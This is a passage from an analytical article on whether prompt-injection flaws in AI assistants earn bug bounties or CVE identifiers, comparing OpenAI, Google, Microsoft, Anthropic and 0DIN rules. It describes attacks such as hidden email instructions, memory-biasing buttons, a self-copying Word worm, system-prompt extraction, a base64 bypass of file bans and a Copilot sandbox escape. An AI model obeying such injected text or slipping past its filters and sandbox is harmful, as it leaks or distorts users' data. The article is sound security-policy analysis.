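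**A misleading summary.** Suppose the attacker's email contains hidden instructions for the assistant to report that the victim's bank account is locked and that she should call a certain number. The victim may lose money if she believes the false summary, but the assistant has sent nothing to the attacker and has done nothing beyond writing the summary.

One argument against calling this a vulnerability is that the attacker could have written the same lie openly in the email, and has not bypassed any access control. But the victim may distrust a stranger's email and still trust a summary from a product her employer bought. The hidden text also keeps her from seeing where the claim came from.

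In 2023 Microsoft's criteria favoured accepting such a report, because they rated manipulated responses as more severe when they were shown directly to other users. Microsoft now requires data theft or a privileged action for a rating of Critical or Important. Google's 2023 table accepted injections into tools whose responses were the basis for decisions that directly affected victims. That criterion would cover a program that screens job applications, where one applicant's hidden text could push the others down the list. It is less clear whether it covers a summary that a person reads and then acts on.

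A flaw in Copilot's email summaries has a CVE identifier, CVE-2026-26133. The incident tracker Rankiteo reports that Permiso Security found the flaw and that attackers could use it for phishing and data theft. Because it also allowed data theft, the case doesn't show whether a deceptive summary alone would have been enough for a CVE.

The effects can also last beyond one answer. Microsoft found more than 50 prompts from 31 companies hidden in website buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". When a user clicked the button, the prompt instructed the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it first. Microsoft warned that this could bias later advice on health, finance and security without the user's knowledge. This is a loss of integrity even though no data leaves the account, because an outsider has changed what the assistant stores about its user.

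A researcher named Måløy demonstrated a more damaging version in Word. *Microsoft Copilot's 'Word worm' still works 144 days after disclosure* (Constantin, 2026) describes how hidden instructions in one document made Copilot alter a report and copy the same instructions into the finished file. The next document that drew on that file could be affected too. No figures leaked, but the victim had asked for neither the changes nor the hidden text, so the test's third question is easier to answer here than for a false summary.

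Microsoft shipped fixes, and Måløy praised its cooperation, but the attack still worked in July 2026. iTnews' *Microsoft can't kill dogged researcher's Copilot for Word worm* reports Måløy's explanation that a model has to read a document to judge whether it is safe, and by then the document has already influenced the output.

### John Russell's four Copilot reports

Microsoft's criteria met a public challenge in January 2026. BleepingComputer (2026), in *Are Copilot prompt injection flaws vulnerabilities or AI limits?*, reported that the company had rejected a security engineer's claim that several prompt injection and sandbox issues in Copilot were vulnerabilities. The engineer, John Russell, had reported four findings, which the security company TecnetOne summarised:

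- A direct injection made Copilot reveal its system prompt.
- An indirect injection had the same result.
- A user could get around Copilot's ban on certain file types by encoding a file in base64, which represents any file as ordinary text. Copilot accepted the text, and the original file could then be rebuilt inside the session.
- A user could run commands in the isolated Linux environment that Copilot uses.

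Microsoft closed the cases because they "do not qualify as security vulnerabilities", according to the blog HackingPassion. The company's reasons, which TecnetOne gives for the four reports collectively, were that the issues crossed no defined security boundary, affected only the user's own session, and gave nobody unauthorised access to data or higher privileges.

Those grounds fit the system prompt findings, given Microsoft's rule on prompt extraction. They fit even the indirect version, in which an outsider supplies the instructions, if the system prompt appears only in the victim's chat. The outsider then learns nothing, and the victim loses none of her own data.

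The commands were also a weak case for a vulnerability unless they reached beyond the isolated environment. The security firm Eye Security examined Copilot's environment and found that its main function was to run Jupyter notebooks, documents containing executable code, so running a command there is close to what Microsoft built it for. Apart from the connection a computer uses to connect to itself, the environment seemed to have one network interface, restricted to a single address.

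*Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* (Lahav, 2026) describes a later attack that supports a stronger report. The attack used a malicious document to break out of Copilot's sandbox. Once a victim had asked Copilot about the document, the attacker could send further prompts into the victim's chat, read the answers and decide what to ask next. In the demonstration, the attacker read the victim's Microsoft 365 data one prompt at a time.

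Russell's file upload finding drew the most attention and is the hardest of the four to judge. He bypassed a Microsoft restriction, but whether he crossed a security boundary depends on what the restriction was for. If it was meant to keep dangerous files away from Microsoft's systems or other customers, bypassing it would matter even before anyone caused damage. If the file could affect only the uploader's isolated session, the bypass looks more like a filter failure. TecnetOne describes no harm to another user.

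Some experts supported Microsoft on different grounds, arguing that prompt injection is an inherent limit of LLMs that nobody can remove without making the product less useful. Russell replied that Anthropic's Claude refused the same inputs, which suggested to him that Microsoft's validation was at fault.

Russell's comparison is reasonable evidence that Microsoft could have blocked those inputs, but it doesn't establish that they harmed anyone. The limits of LLMs are a weak reason to close a report, because the mail assistant leak depends on the same limitation and Microsoft would rate it Critical. Microsoft's argument about impact was stronger, and based on the published descriptions, it holds for at least three of the findings.

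Critics also had an example that fits the test better than Russell's own. One expert described a prompt hidden in a Word document that made Copilot behave erratically and crash when it read the file. If an outsider sent someone that document, the recipient would lose the use of the assistant, which is a loss of availability. The severity would depend on whether the crash ended one chat or kept the assistant from working afterwards.

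According to HackingPassion, Microsoft did patch another Copilot attack, Reprompt, a week after Russell's disclosure. In that attack, a single click let an attacker's server send Copilot one command after another. The attacker could collect the victim's location, recently accessed files and conversation history, and the theft continued after the victim closed Copilot.

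## What bug bounties cover and what they exclude

Even when a report demonstrates a serious security impact, a vendor usually pays only if the flaw affects a listed product, nobody has reported it before, and the vendor's own staff can reproduce the attack. Microsoft also reserves the right to reject submissions "at our sole discretion", and OpenAI keeps similar discretion over rewards. Vendors fix some flaws they would not pay for, and in those cases Microsoft may publicly credit the finder.

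### OpenAI's two programmes

OpenAI has run two public bug bounties since 25 March 2026. The original, now called the Security Bug Bounty, covers conventional flaws, including any that let users reach data or functions beyond their permissions. OpenAI had rewarded 409 vulnerabilities through it by that date, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*. The newer Safety Bug Bounty accepts reports of abuse and safety risks "even if they don't meet the criteria for a security vulnerability" (OpenAI, 2026).

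Third-party prompt injection is first on the new programme's list. To qualify, the attacker's text must reliably hijack a victim's agent and make it leak the victim's sensitive information or do something harmful. Agents here are products that act on the user's behalf, such as ChatGPT Agent or OpenAI's Atlas browser. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* also lists the coding tool Codex and the connectors that give ChatGPT access to outside services.

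A finder therefore no longer has to argue with OpenAI over labels, as Rehberger did in 2024. His second memory report, in which a planted memory sent every later conversation to an attacker, would easily fit the new entry. His first report is a harder case because the false memories didn't leak any data. He would have to show that writing them was a harmful action, and OpenAI asks for "plausible and material harm" when a harmful action is not on its list.

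ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty* describes the programme's other conditions. The problem must lie in the design or implementation of a current product, there must be clear steps that would address it, and researchers may attack only test accounts they own. OpenAI says it pays for bug fixes and "cannot reward requests for general product improvements". This keeps part of its 2023 argument that model safety issues are not discrete bugs. OpenAI could still refuse a report that shows only that an agent obeys text on web pages and proposes better training, but a researcher who also points out that the agent loads images from any address can propose a specific fix.

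Jailbreaks remain out of scope. OpenAI's examples include a model using rude language or returning information that is easy to find with a search engine. OpenAI runs private campaigns for some kinds of harm, and researchers can apply to join them. Earlier campaigns covered biological risks in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5.

The two programmes pay very different amounts. The Safety Bug Bounty pays up to $7,500, for severe problems that reproduce consistently. The security programme started in 2023 with a maximum of $20,000, which OpenAI raised to $100,000 in March 2025, as ITPro's *OpenAI announces five-fold increase in bug bounty reward* reports. In November 2026 it raised most of the ordinary rewards too. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, gives these details:

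- A critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT, Codex or the API platform can earn a base reward of up to $30,000.
- The base maximum for exceptional critical findings stays at $100,000, but bonuses can bring the total to $172,000.
- The midpoints of the ranges for medium, high and critical findings more than quadrupled on average.
- Good reports earn a multiple of the base reward, and researchers who keep contributing move up a five-tier loyalty scheme with larger bonuses.

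OpenAI also plans short campaigns with separate bonuses for newly launched features. These campaigns could suit prompt injection well, since plugins, memory and connectors each gave attackers a new route when OpenAI added them.

The increase applies to the security programme, so the choice of programme now affects a finder's income more than it did in March. An injection that takes data from a victim's account could plausibly belong to either programme, and the finder has a financial reason to argue that it is a security vulnerability.

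### Google and Microsoft

When Google started its AI Vulnerability Reward Program in October 2025, it addressed this problem more simply by having a single panel review all rewards. The panel pays the highest amount available under either the abuse table or the security table, so a finder loses no money by choosing the wrong one.

Google pays up to $20,000 for an attack that changes a victim's account or data in a flagship product, and up to $15,000 in a standard one, according to SecurityWeek. Stealing sensitive data earns up to $15,000 in both, and up to $10,000 in Google's remaining products. Google's maximum reward in flagship products is therefore higher for changes than for data theft, whereas Microsoft treats data theft and privileged actions alike in its severity ratings. OODA Loop gives the overall maximum for Google's programme as $30,000, which probably includes bonuses.

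Before the new programme, AI flaws were a small part of Google's bounty spending. TechRadar reports that Google paid a little over $430,000 for them in the preceding two years. The company paid about $12 million across all its bounties in 2024 alone.

Microsoft's AI bounty opened in October 2023. Its November 2024 terms cover the consumer versions of Copilot (on the web, in the Edge browser, in Windows and on phones) and Bing's generative search. Reports about related online services go to a separate Microsoft 365 bounty. Microsoft has since extended its bounties to all its products and to third-party code, according to ITPro.

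The terms exclude injections that affect only the attacker or produce content only the attacker sees. This rules out most direct injections, such as a user getting Copilot to give an absurd answer. It would also have ruled out most of what John Russell reported.

Microsoft pays only for flaws it rates Critical or Important, and the amount also depends on the quality of the report:

| Report quality | Critical | Important |
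|---|---|---|
| High | $30,000 | $12,000 |
| Medium | $20,000 | $6,000 |
| Low | $12,000 | $4,000 |

Microsoft pays nothing for a flaw rated Moderate or Low, although it still counts the flaw as a vulnerability. A good report needs clear steps, in writing or on video, that let an engineer quickly reproduce and understand the problem. Microsoft also asks for the conversation ID, which Copilot shows when the user types a command, so that staff can find the exchange.

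Some of Microsoft's general exclusions could apply to real prompt injections. The company does not normally pay for denial of service, which would include a document that crashes Copilot, or for flaws that need "extensive or unlikely user actions". Users are likely to ask a mail assistant about recent mail, but an attack that needs the victim to paste a long text into Copilot might fall under the second exclusion.

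Microsoft can also decline flaws in any category for which it is "actively investigating broad mitigations". This clause probably applies to a particular route that Microsoft is already closing across several products. Microsoft can't intend it to cover all its ongoing work on defences, because that would exclude nearly every prompt injection, and the same terms offer up to $30,000 for inference manipulation, the class to which Microsoft assigns prompt injection. A finder can't know in advance whether Microsoft is already closing the route they used.

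Researchers must also avoid accessing other people's data. To test a leak like the one in the mail assistant example, a researcher sets up two accounts, sends the malicious email from one to the other and steals a message written for the test. Microsoft encourages this and forbids phishing attempts against real people, including its own employees.

### Anthropic and Meta

*Abuse risks are often inherent to product features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2026) places Anthropic and Meta among nine companies that actively support AI reports. The paper, written for the 2026 USENIX Security Symposium, is a newer version of the Edinburgh researchers' study of 264 AI vendors.

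Anthropic's policy invites reports of model safety concerns in Claude, and Piao and colleagues note that the company expanded its bounty to improve its safeguards. OpenAI mostly limits such work to private campaigns. Anthropic's clearest statement on prompt injection is its October 2025 reply to Rehberger, which confirmed that data exfiltration flaws like the one he reported were in scope.

Bug bounties commonly exclude flaws the vendor's staff already know about, and Anthropic refused to pay Ayush Paul for reporting one. Google's 2023 criteria also excluded known issues. Microsoft pays only the first person to report a flaw, although it may pay a later finder for new information. Without this rule, several people could claim money for the same flaw. But outsiders can't check what a vendor's staff had already found, so the finder has to take the company's word for it.

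Meta's rules exclude problems that "cannot consistently be reproduced". Meta also lists factors that reduce a payment, such as the exposed material being "intentionally scrapable", meaning that Meta already allows outsiders to collect it automatically. An injection that leaked a public profile would presumably earn less than one that leaked private messages, even if both attacks worked the same way.

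### What the mail assistant report could earn

A finder can also sell a report to someone other than the vendor. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, runs a bounty called 0DIN that pays for flaws in other companies' AI products, among them Copilot, Atlas, the coding tool Cursor and Perplexity's Comet browser. 0DIN's *Program Scope* divides injections by what the attacker gains:

- reading data the application should not disclose earns $1,000 to $5,000;
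- changing or deleting data earns $2,500 to $7,500;
- running commands or code earns $5,000 to $15,000.

Attacks that affect only the model's output, such as jailbreaks, belong to a separate category for models. Like the security impact test, this scheme doesn't depend on which component was at fault. Not every product is eligible under it. 0DIN marks prompt injection "N/A" for Gemini in Google Workspace.

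The table applies the published rules to the mail assistant leak, assuming that the flaw is in a covered product.

| Programme | How the leak would count | Published reward | A condition the report could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty | Third-party injection that leaks sensitive information | Up to $7,500 | The attack works in at least half of attempts |
| Google AI Vulnerability Reward Program | Theft of sensitive data | Up to $15,000 in a flagship or standard product | Google does not already know about the flaw |
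| Microsoft AI bounty | Critical if the image loads by itself, Important if the victim must click | $12,000 to $30,000, or $4,000 to $12,000 | Microsoft is not already working on a broad mitigation |
| Mozilla's 0DIN | Unauthorised reading of data | $1,000 to $5,000 | 0DIN lists the product as eligible for injection |

The classification is not always obvious. 0DIN lists network requests to an attacker's server as an example of execution, and the mail assistant makes such a request when it loads the image, so a finder could argue for a bounty of $5,000 to $15,000.

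### OpenAI's 50% rule

OpenAI accepts a report of a third-party prompt injection only if the behaviour is "reproducible at least 50% of the time". This standard is demanding because plain injections seldom work against many recent models.

Suppose that the attacker's email makes the mail assistant leak a message in 8% of attempts. The report clearly fails OpenAI's rule. But if the attacker sends the email to 50 people, one success is enough to steal something. Each recipient has a 92% chance of escaping. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that all 50 escape is 0.92 multiplied by itself 50 times, or about 1.5%. The probability of at least one leak is therefore:

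1 − 0.92^50 ≈ 0.98

An attack that usually fails thus has a 98% chance of working on at least one of the 50 people, and on average four of them have a message leaked. With nine recipients, a leak is already more likely than not. If the email works only 1% of the time, sending it to 69 people gives an even chance of a leak and costs almost nothing.

The chance of at least one leak depends on whether the 50 attempts are independent. All 50 people may use the same version of the assistant, with a filter that either catches the email or misses it. In the extreme case, the email works on everybody or nobody, so the chance of at least one leak falls to 8%, but a success exposes all 50 people. The average number of victims is still four. Real attacks probably fall between these cases, because the same model can respond differently to the same text and people's mailboxes differ. The vendor might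 also notice the first emails and block the rest.

OpenAI did not explain in its announcement why it chose 50%. One practical reason for a triage team to want a threshold is that the analyst has to see the attack work. An injection that succeeds 8% of the time has a 43% chance of failing in all ten of ten attempts. If that happens, the analyst can't tell a real flaw from an invented one.

Reports of invented flaws have become a serious burden for the people who handle them. In October 2026 Google temporarily stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through its open-source bounty after a sharp rise in automated submissions, many of them invalid. It had warned in March about AI-generated reports of bugs that did not exist (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*). GitHub split its bounty into public and private schemes in July after what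 Hale describes as a similar flood (2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*). Both programmes deal largely with ordinary software, but the same tools can write a convincing account of an invented prompt injection. If a programme requires an injection to work reliably, an analyst can close a doubtful report after a few attempts to reproduce it.

A reliable attack also makes it easier to test a repair. Suppose an injection works half the time, then fails five times in a row after the engineers change something. If the change had done nothing, five straight failures would happen only about 3% of the time. For an injection that works 8% of the time, the engineers need 36 consecutive failures to get that probability below 5%. To detect a drop in the success rate from 8% to 4%, they would need several hundred attempts on each version.

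OpenAI gives a related reason for rewarding good demonstrations. Pogorelec reports that a reliable proof of concept helps engineers isolate the bug, see when an attacker can exploit it and understand its impact. An attack that rarely works may not point to any specific defect. If it doesn't, the remedy is more training, which is the kind of general improvement OpenAI does not pay for.

These arguments justify requiring some minimum amount of evidence better than they justify a 50% threshold. A researcher can run an attack 200 times with a script and submit the logs, and a vendor can repeat the test just as easily. OpenAI already uses its own models to reproduce vulnerabilities and test fixes in a project called Defense Factory. Security teams also handle ordinary flaws that can be exploited only some of the time, such as race conditions, where an attack depends on two operations happening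 in a particular order.

The threshold is also unreliable if the analyst makes only a few attempts. In ten tries, an injection with a true success rate of 40% will succeed at least five times in 37% of cases, and one with a true rate of 60% will succeed fewer than five times in 17% of cases. OpenAI did not specify a number of attempts in its announcement.

An attack's success rate depends on how well the researcher words it. Claude repeatedly refused Rehberger's file upload attack until he reworded it, although the upload route was open throughout. A criminal could also improve the wording, so a report with a low success rate can describe a flaw that someone else will exploit more reliably. Under the 50% rule, the researcher has to do this rewording before OpenAI will pay.

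A researcher may be able to avoid the problem by concentrating on the component that fails every time. If the mail assistant loads images from any address, the researcher can ask it directly to display one from a test server and get the same result on each attempt. On its own, however, that demonstration looks much like the image behaviour that OpenAI called a feature in 2023. The researcher still needs the injection to show that an outsider can use the behaviour against somebody.

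### How widespread the exclusions are

Most AI companies publish far less detail than these vendors. Piao and colleagues looked for disclosure policies at 264 companies, which they drew from the market research firm Gartner's lists of AI products in nine categories after removing duplicates. They searched company websites, bounty platforms, search engines and the standard file where websites publish security contacts, and found 168 documents. Two team members independently classified a sample of 100 passages about AI and agreed closely before one of them classified the rest. The team also used archived versions of the policies to trace changes up to August 2025.

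Ninety-six companies (36%) have no reporting channel. Only 48 companies (18%) mention AI vulnerabilities in their policies. The share is highest among companies that make models, at 48%. Among companies that sell platforms for data science and machine learning, 68% have no reporting channel.

Ten of the 14 policies that take a position on prompt injection accept it, compared with three of the 11 that take a position on jailbreaks. These numbers are small, so if two of the ten companies changed their minds about injection, the acceptance rate would fall from 71% to 57%. The difference is still in the direction expected from the security impact test.

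Policies are more consistent about harms than about techniques. All nine that mention unauthorised access to data accept reports of it, and all eight that mention failures of authorisation, the checks on what each user may do, accept reports of those. An injection often causes one of these harms, so a finder would do well to report the harm first, for example that an outsider read a private message, and then explain the injection. The study covers written policies rather than decisions on individual reports, so it can't show how much this helps.

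Piao and colleagues also counted the reasons companies gave for excluding AI issues of any kind, including false statements and offensive output:

| Reason for exclusion | Number of vendors |
|---|---|
| No sufficient demonstrable impact | 8 |
| Expected behaviour of the model | 7 |
| Lack of reproducibility | 5 |
| Low risk | 4 |
| No possible patch | 2 |

Only two vendors argued that nobody can patch the problem. One was OpenAI, which gave this reason for its 2023 exclusions. GitHub was more candid than most, saying it accepted a low risk as a trade-off between security and usability. Vendors had closed several of the early injection reports on the grounds that the behaviour was expected, and that argument was still common in August 2025.

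Most companies that pay for AI flaws pay their ordinary rates. Of the 33 bounty programmes for which researchers found public reward information on AI vulnerabilities, 20 used the same prices as for other flaws, nine paid more than for most conventional flaws of comparable severity, and four paid less. No company's maximum for an AI flaw exceeded its maximum for a conventional one. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty, which opened after the researchers collected their data, also pays less for AI flaws than for conventional ones.

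A company may accept a prompt injection report even if its policy doesn't mention prompt injection. The study counts 115 companies that accept vulnerability reports but have not adapted their policies to AI. One of them, Cursor, has nevertheless patched a flaw that let an attacker run code through a prompt injection. HackerOne and Bugcrowd have also added AI categories to their submission forms, so a researcher can file an injection report with a company whose policy doesn't mention the subject, but can't tell beforehand whether it is in scope.

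Many applications also run on another company's model. If the mail assistant's developer has no policy on AI flaws, the finder may not know whether to report the flaw to the developer or the model maker, or even which model the assistant uses. Piao and colleagues recommend that developers either pass relevant reports to the model maker or name the AI services they depend on and direct researchers to the right policy.

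## When an injection flaw qualifies for a CVE identifier

A vendor's decision to pay for a flaw is separate from its decision to give the flaw a CVE identifier. Every CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) has to follow the CVE Program's rules for assigning identifiers. Version 4.0 of these rules took effect on 8 August 2024. The programme has revised them twice since then, and version 4.2.0 has been in force since 25 August 2026.

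The rules set out what a CNA must, should and may do. Most of the rules that determine whether an injection flaw qualifies are recommendations, so two CNAs can reach different decisions about the same flaw without breaking a rule.

### Whether there is a vulnerability

A CNA first decides whether the flaw is a vulnerability. The CVE definition includes harm to confidentiality, integrity or availability, and also the violation of an "explicit or implicit security policy". The word "implicit" supports counting the mail assistant flaw as a vulnerability, because customers reasonably assume that a stranger's email cannot make the assistant send their messages elsewhere, even if the developer never promised this in writing.

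Under rule 4.1.2, behaviour without a security impact should not count as a vulnerability. The rule's examples of impact are greater access for the attacker, reduced availability of the target, or another violation of security policy. Microsoft and Google use similar criteria. The mail assistant leak meets this test because the attacker can read a message they previously could not access.

If a supplier decides that its product has a vulnerability, other CNAs should agree (4.1.1), but there is no equivalent rule for a supplier that denies having one. Slack described what PromptArmor had found as intended behaviour, but that alone would not have obliged a CNA to reject the flaw.

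A CNA needs "reasonable evidence" of a vulnerability, but the rules set no minimum success rate. An injection too unreliable for OpenAI's 50% rule could therefore still get a CVE identifier.

Version 4.2.0 added detail on insecure default settings. Under rule 4.1.3, a CNA may accept a default setting that is consistently well documented and widely known, but it should treat a setting as a vulnerability if the security effects are surprising or poorly documented, or if the setting enables direct exploitation. In Rehberger's file upload case, Anthropic's documentation had warned of the danger only in general terms. Few users would have guessed that the default network setting allowed uploads to a stranger's account, so the rule favours calling this a vulnerability.

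A CNA can also change its view of a behaviour as circumstances change. Rule 4.1.13 gives the example of encryption methods that became insecure as computers got faster. Similarly, the behaviour that Preamble reported in 2022 became more dangerous once assistants had access to private data.

### Getting past a filter

Many products scan incoming text for injected instructions, and researchers regularly find wordings that the scanner misses. The CVE Program's rule 4.1.6, which was 4.1.7 in version 4.0, keeps most of these findings out of the CVE list. Under the 2024 wording, bypassing a detector should not count as a vulnerability unless, for example, the product explicitly claimed to detect a specific pattern and failed to. The current wording covers "inherently imperfect" techniques for detecting attacks or making them harder. It allows exceptions, for example when the technique is fundamentally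 ineffective or the product's implementation of it has a specific vulnerability.

Suppose the mail assistant's developer advertises a filter that catches white text on a white background, and a tester finds that it misses such text inside tables. Under the 2024 wording, the advertisement would have helped the tester's case for a CVE identifier. The current exceptions don't mention the vendor's claims, although a CNA may still consider them when it judges whether someone has violated a security policy. The tester's better argument now is that the filter has a specific bug, its failure to scan tables. A tester who only rephrases an instruction until the filter lets it through can't cite the advertisement or a specific bug.

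The exception for fundamentally ineffective techniques is harder to apply. Nasr and colleagues bypassed most of the defences they tested, so a researcher could argue that injection filters are fundamentally ineffective. A CNA could answer that a filter that stops most ordinary attacks is still useful. Even if the researcher won that argument, the bypass would need a security impact to count as a vulnerability.

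Whether an injection flaw qualifies for a CVE identifier depends mainly on what happens after the injection succeeds. Keller reports in *No CVE, no problem?*, a post for the security company Zafran, that the CVE Program's AI working group reached a similar conclusion early on. In the group's view, injections that only bypass detection generally don't qualify, while those that expose personal data can.

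Small changes to the mail assistant case change the likely decision:

| What happens | Likely decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The hidden instructions get past the filter, and the assistant adds an odd sentence to its answer | No CVE | No security impact (4.1.2) |
| The same instructions send a confidential message to the attacker | CVE | The attacker gains access to the victim's mail (4.1.2) |
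| The victim persuades the assistant to write something its maker forbids | No CVE | Nobody gains access to anything (4.1.2) |
| The email makes the assistant crash whenever it searches the mailbox | CVE | The victim loses the use of the assistant (4.1.2) |
| The assistant's summary contains a false warning and the attacker's phone number | Unclear, so probably a CVE | A CNA in doubt should assign (4.4.3) |
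| The leak affects an assistant that an employer built only for its own staff | No CVE | The product was never publicly available (4.2.10) |

The crash could get a CVE identifier but no bounty from Microsoft, which does not normally pay for denial of service. In an unclear case like the false warning, a bounty analyst who cannot reproduce or classify the report will often close it, but a CNA that still can't decide after a good-faith effort should assign an identifier, so that people have a name for what the rules call a "vulnerability-like" issue.

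### One identifier or several

Under rule 4.1.10, conditions that cause a vulnerability only in combination count as one vulnerability. The example in the rules is a buffer overflow (a program writing past the memory reserved for its data) that occurs only after an arithmetic error. The mail leak also needs two conditions, a model that follows the injected instructions and an application that loads outside images, so it should get one identifier.

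Suppose a researcher then finds that the assistant can also leak the message through a calendar tool, by writing it into an invitation to the attacker. Rule 4.1.9 (4.1.10 in version 4.0) recommends that the CNA consider whether the flaws are "independently fixable". The developer would have to block outside images and close the calendar route separately, which suggests two vulnerabilities.

It makes more sense to count the repairs that engineers can make than to treat both leaks as having one cause. A model that never obeyed injected text would stop both, but nobody knows how to build one. If the CNA remains uncertain, it should assign one identifier (4.2.12). If a repair leaves a gap, the CNA may reuse the old identifier or assign a new one (4.2.8).

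When many applications use the same model, an injection flaw may need one identifier or several. Rule 4.2.14 covers products that are vulnerable because they use another product's functionality. The CNA must assign each vulnerable product its own identifier if there is a secure way to use that functionality, and a single identifier covering all of them if there isn't.

A mail assistant can use an LLM and still prevent this leak by blocking every route out, which is an argument for giving each leaky assistant its own CVE identifier. David C's view that prompt injection may never be fully prevented could instead support a single identifier for the model and every application built on it. That identifier would be of little use to customers, because it would cover applications whether or not they had blocked the routes. A CNA that is unsure whether there is a secure way to use the model should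 assign separate identifiers.

### Flaws without a fix and flaws in hosted services

An injection flaw should not be refused a CVE identifier just because models behave this way or because nobody can fix it, though vendors have closed reports for both reasons. Rule 4.2.3 forbids a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) to decide solely by the type of technology, and gives AI, machine learning and cloud services as examples. Rule 4.2.7 says a CNA should assign an identifier to a vulnerability whether or not a fix is available. Under that rule, OpenAI's 2023 argument that model safety issues cannot be directly fixed does not justify withholding an identifier from a vulnerability, though it may justify not paying for reports of such issues.

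OpenAI's assignment policy, published on 20 November 2025, is narrower than the CVE rules. The company generally assigns identifiers to flaws in software it distributes, but not to flaws on its servers. It also requires a flaw to be exploitable and important.

Under this policy, the image leak that Rehberger found in ChatGPT could get a CVE identifier for the macOS app but probably not for the web version. OpenAI distributed the app, and users needed a new version to be safe, whereas OpenAI could update the web version for everyone at once.

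Other vendors assign CVE identifiers to some flaws that customers don't have to fix. Microsoft started doing this for cloud flaws in June 2024, and Google later announced a similar practice, according to the minutes of the CVE Board (2024), which approves the rules. If a flaw exists only in hosted services, the CNA must tag its record to show this.

OpenAI's policy may be compatible with rule 4.2.3, because the company can argue that it excludes server flaws because customers have nothing to install, not because of the technology involved. That argument is weaker for a leak of private data. Under rule 4.2.2, a CNA should assign a CVE identifier to a flaw and publish it if the flaw could cause significant harm or if people outside the vendor need to assess their risk. A company whose confidential messages may have reached an outsider needs to assess its risk even after the vendor has fixed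 the flaw.

### CWE-1427 and the cause of an injection

A CVE record must give the type or cause of the vulnerability, preferably by citing a CWE entry. Version 4.2.0 lets a CNA leave this out temporarily if it cannot yet determine the cause. The entry for prompt injection is CWE-1427. Two contributors sent in proposals on the subject in 2023. Max Rattray of the security company Praetorian submitted the entry in June 2024, and CWE added it in version 4.16 of the list.

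CWE-1427 is a subtype of CWE-77, the entry for command injection, in which a program builds a command from outside input without making special characters harmless. Making them harmless is the "neutralization" in both entries' titles, and it works for conventional commands because only certain characters have a special function. A developer can remove markup tags from an email but can't remove every sentence that a model might treat as an instruction.

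Under its mapping notes, CWE-1427 applies only when the application failed to neutralise input while generating the prompt. Some jailbreaks and indirect injections belong under other entries. In an indirect injection, the mistake may instead be that the application built the prompt from a third-party source it should not have trusted.

The distinction makes sense because CWE classifies flaws by the underlying mistake. If a developer pastes a user's question into the system prompt with nothing to separate the two, the mistake is in how the application builds the prompt. The mail assistant's developer might have labelled every email correctly but still made a mistake by putting a stranger's email next to a confidential one. CWE-349, which covers accepting untrusted data along with trusted data, describes that mistake more closely. The record for DeepSeek-Reasonix cites both entries.

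CWE-1427 lists both the training of the model and the design and integration of the application among the stages where the weakness can arise, so it does not settle whether the model maker or the application developer is responsible.

The choice of CWE entry affects counts of injection flaws, although it does not decide whether a flaw gets a CVE identifier. In November 2026, CWE-1427 had 29 CVE records. The number of injection flaws with identifiers is probably higher, because a CNA that follows the mapping notes may file an indirect injection under another entry.

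AI flaws of all kinds are a small part of the CVE list. Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, used a system of AI agents to classify about 128,000 records from 2021 to 2025. Roughly 2,000 (about 1.57%) were relevant to AI, and about two thirds of those concerned traditional flaws.

### The AI working group

The CVE rules don't specifically address prompt injection, so CNAs have to apply the general rules. According to Keller, the programme formed an AI working group in August 2024 to develop guidance on which AI flaws should get identifiers. By December the group had 30 members and had written a survey on what is "CVE-able" in AI. The CVE Board's minutes for 11 December record one member's concern that, without clear guidelines, outside organisations might shape the scope of AI CVEs and make it inconsistent.

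On 8 January the CVE Board (2025) discussed a document the group was drafting to set out the programme's position and guide its messages to CNAs. The Board also agreed to draft a blog post on the group's findings and discussed explaining the reasoning early so that the formal guidance would not surprise people.

Members were asked in the survey for their views and for specific cases in which they would assign a CVE identifier. On 22 January the group told the CVE Board (2025) that the survey had produced "surprisingly mixed results". The minutes do not give figures or describe the cases, so the disagreement may have been about prompt injection or about other kinds of AI flaw. Terminology may have contributed, since the group was still working out how to distinguish models, systems, architecture and parameters in its guidance.

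On 1 October the group presented a draft playbook for organisations that release AI products to the CVE Board (2025). The playbook covered prompt injection and flaws in how programs load saved model files. The group emphasised that most problems arise in the applications that use models rather than in the models. On that view, the CVE record for the mail assistant leak would name the assistant as the affected product.

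The Board discussed whether to publish the playbook as a white paper or a blog post, and whether its distinctions between vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploits were precise enough. Adding case studies to the CVE website also had broad support. Examples might help CNAs more than another definition, since the survey suggests that people familiar with the rules still disagreed about how to apply them.

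The programme does not appear to have published a final version of the playbook. Version 4.2.0 of the rules clarified how to treat filter bypasses and default settings. Both changes are useful in injection cases, but neither is specific to AI.

By then the CVE Program was occupied with the many flaws that AI tools were finding in all kinds of software. More than 700 people from 70 countries registered for a forum it held on the subject on 30 July (CVE Program, 2026). Participants complained about duplicate and invented reports, and about the work of deciding which findings qualify for a CVE. The forum produced no guidance on when a prompt injection qualifies.

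The volume also leaves CNAs less time for difficult cases. By August 2026, GitHub had published more than 7,000 identifiers that year, which its employee Madison Ficorilli believed was an annual record for any CNA (Cybersecurity Dive, 2026).

Rule 4.4.4 requires the programme to consider changing its rules if a consensus develops about a "vulnerability-like" issue. The survey suggests there was no such consensus on AI flaws in early 2025.

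### Which AI vendors decide for themselves

The rules leave so much to judgement that it matters which organisation applies them. Rule 4.2.1 gives the CNA with the most appropriate scope the first opportunity to assign an identifier. This is usually the vendor, if the vendor is a CNA.

Microsoft, Google and GitHub have been CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) for years, and OpenAI is also one. Anthropic became a CNA on 28 July 2026, according to Callahan's *Anthropic’s CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery* (2026). Its scope covers software, services and open-source projects that it develops, maintains or distributes, so it includes flaws in Claude's hosted service. In April, an official at CISA, the US agency that funds the CVE Program, had said that AI companies should be better represented in the programme, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies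 to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). The programme had 502 CNAs at the end of March and more than 530 by August (Government Executive, 2026).

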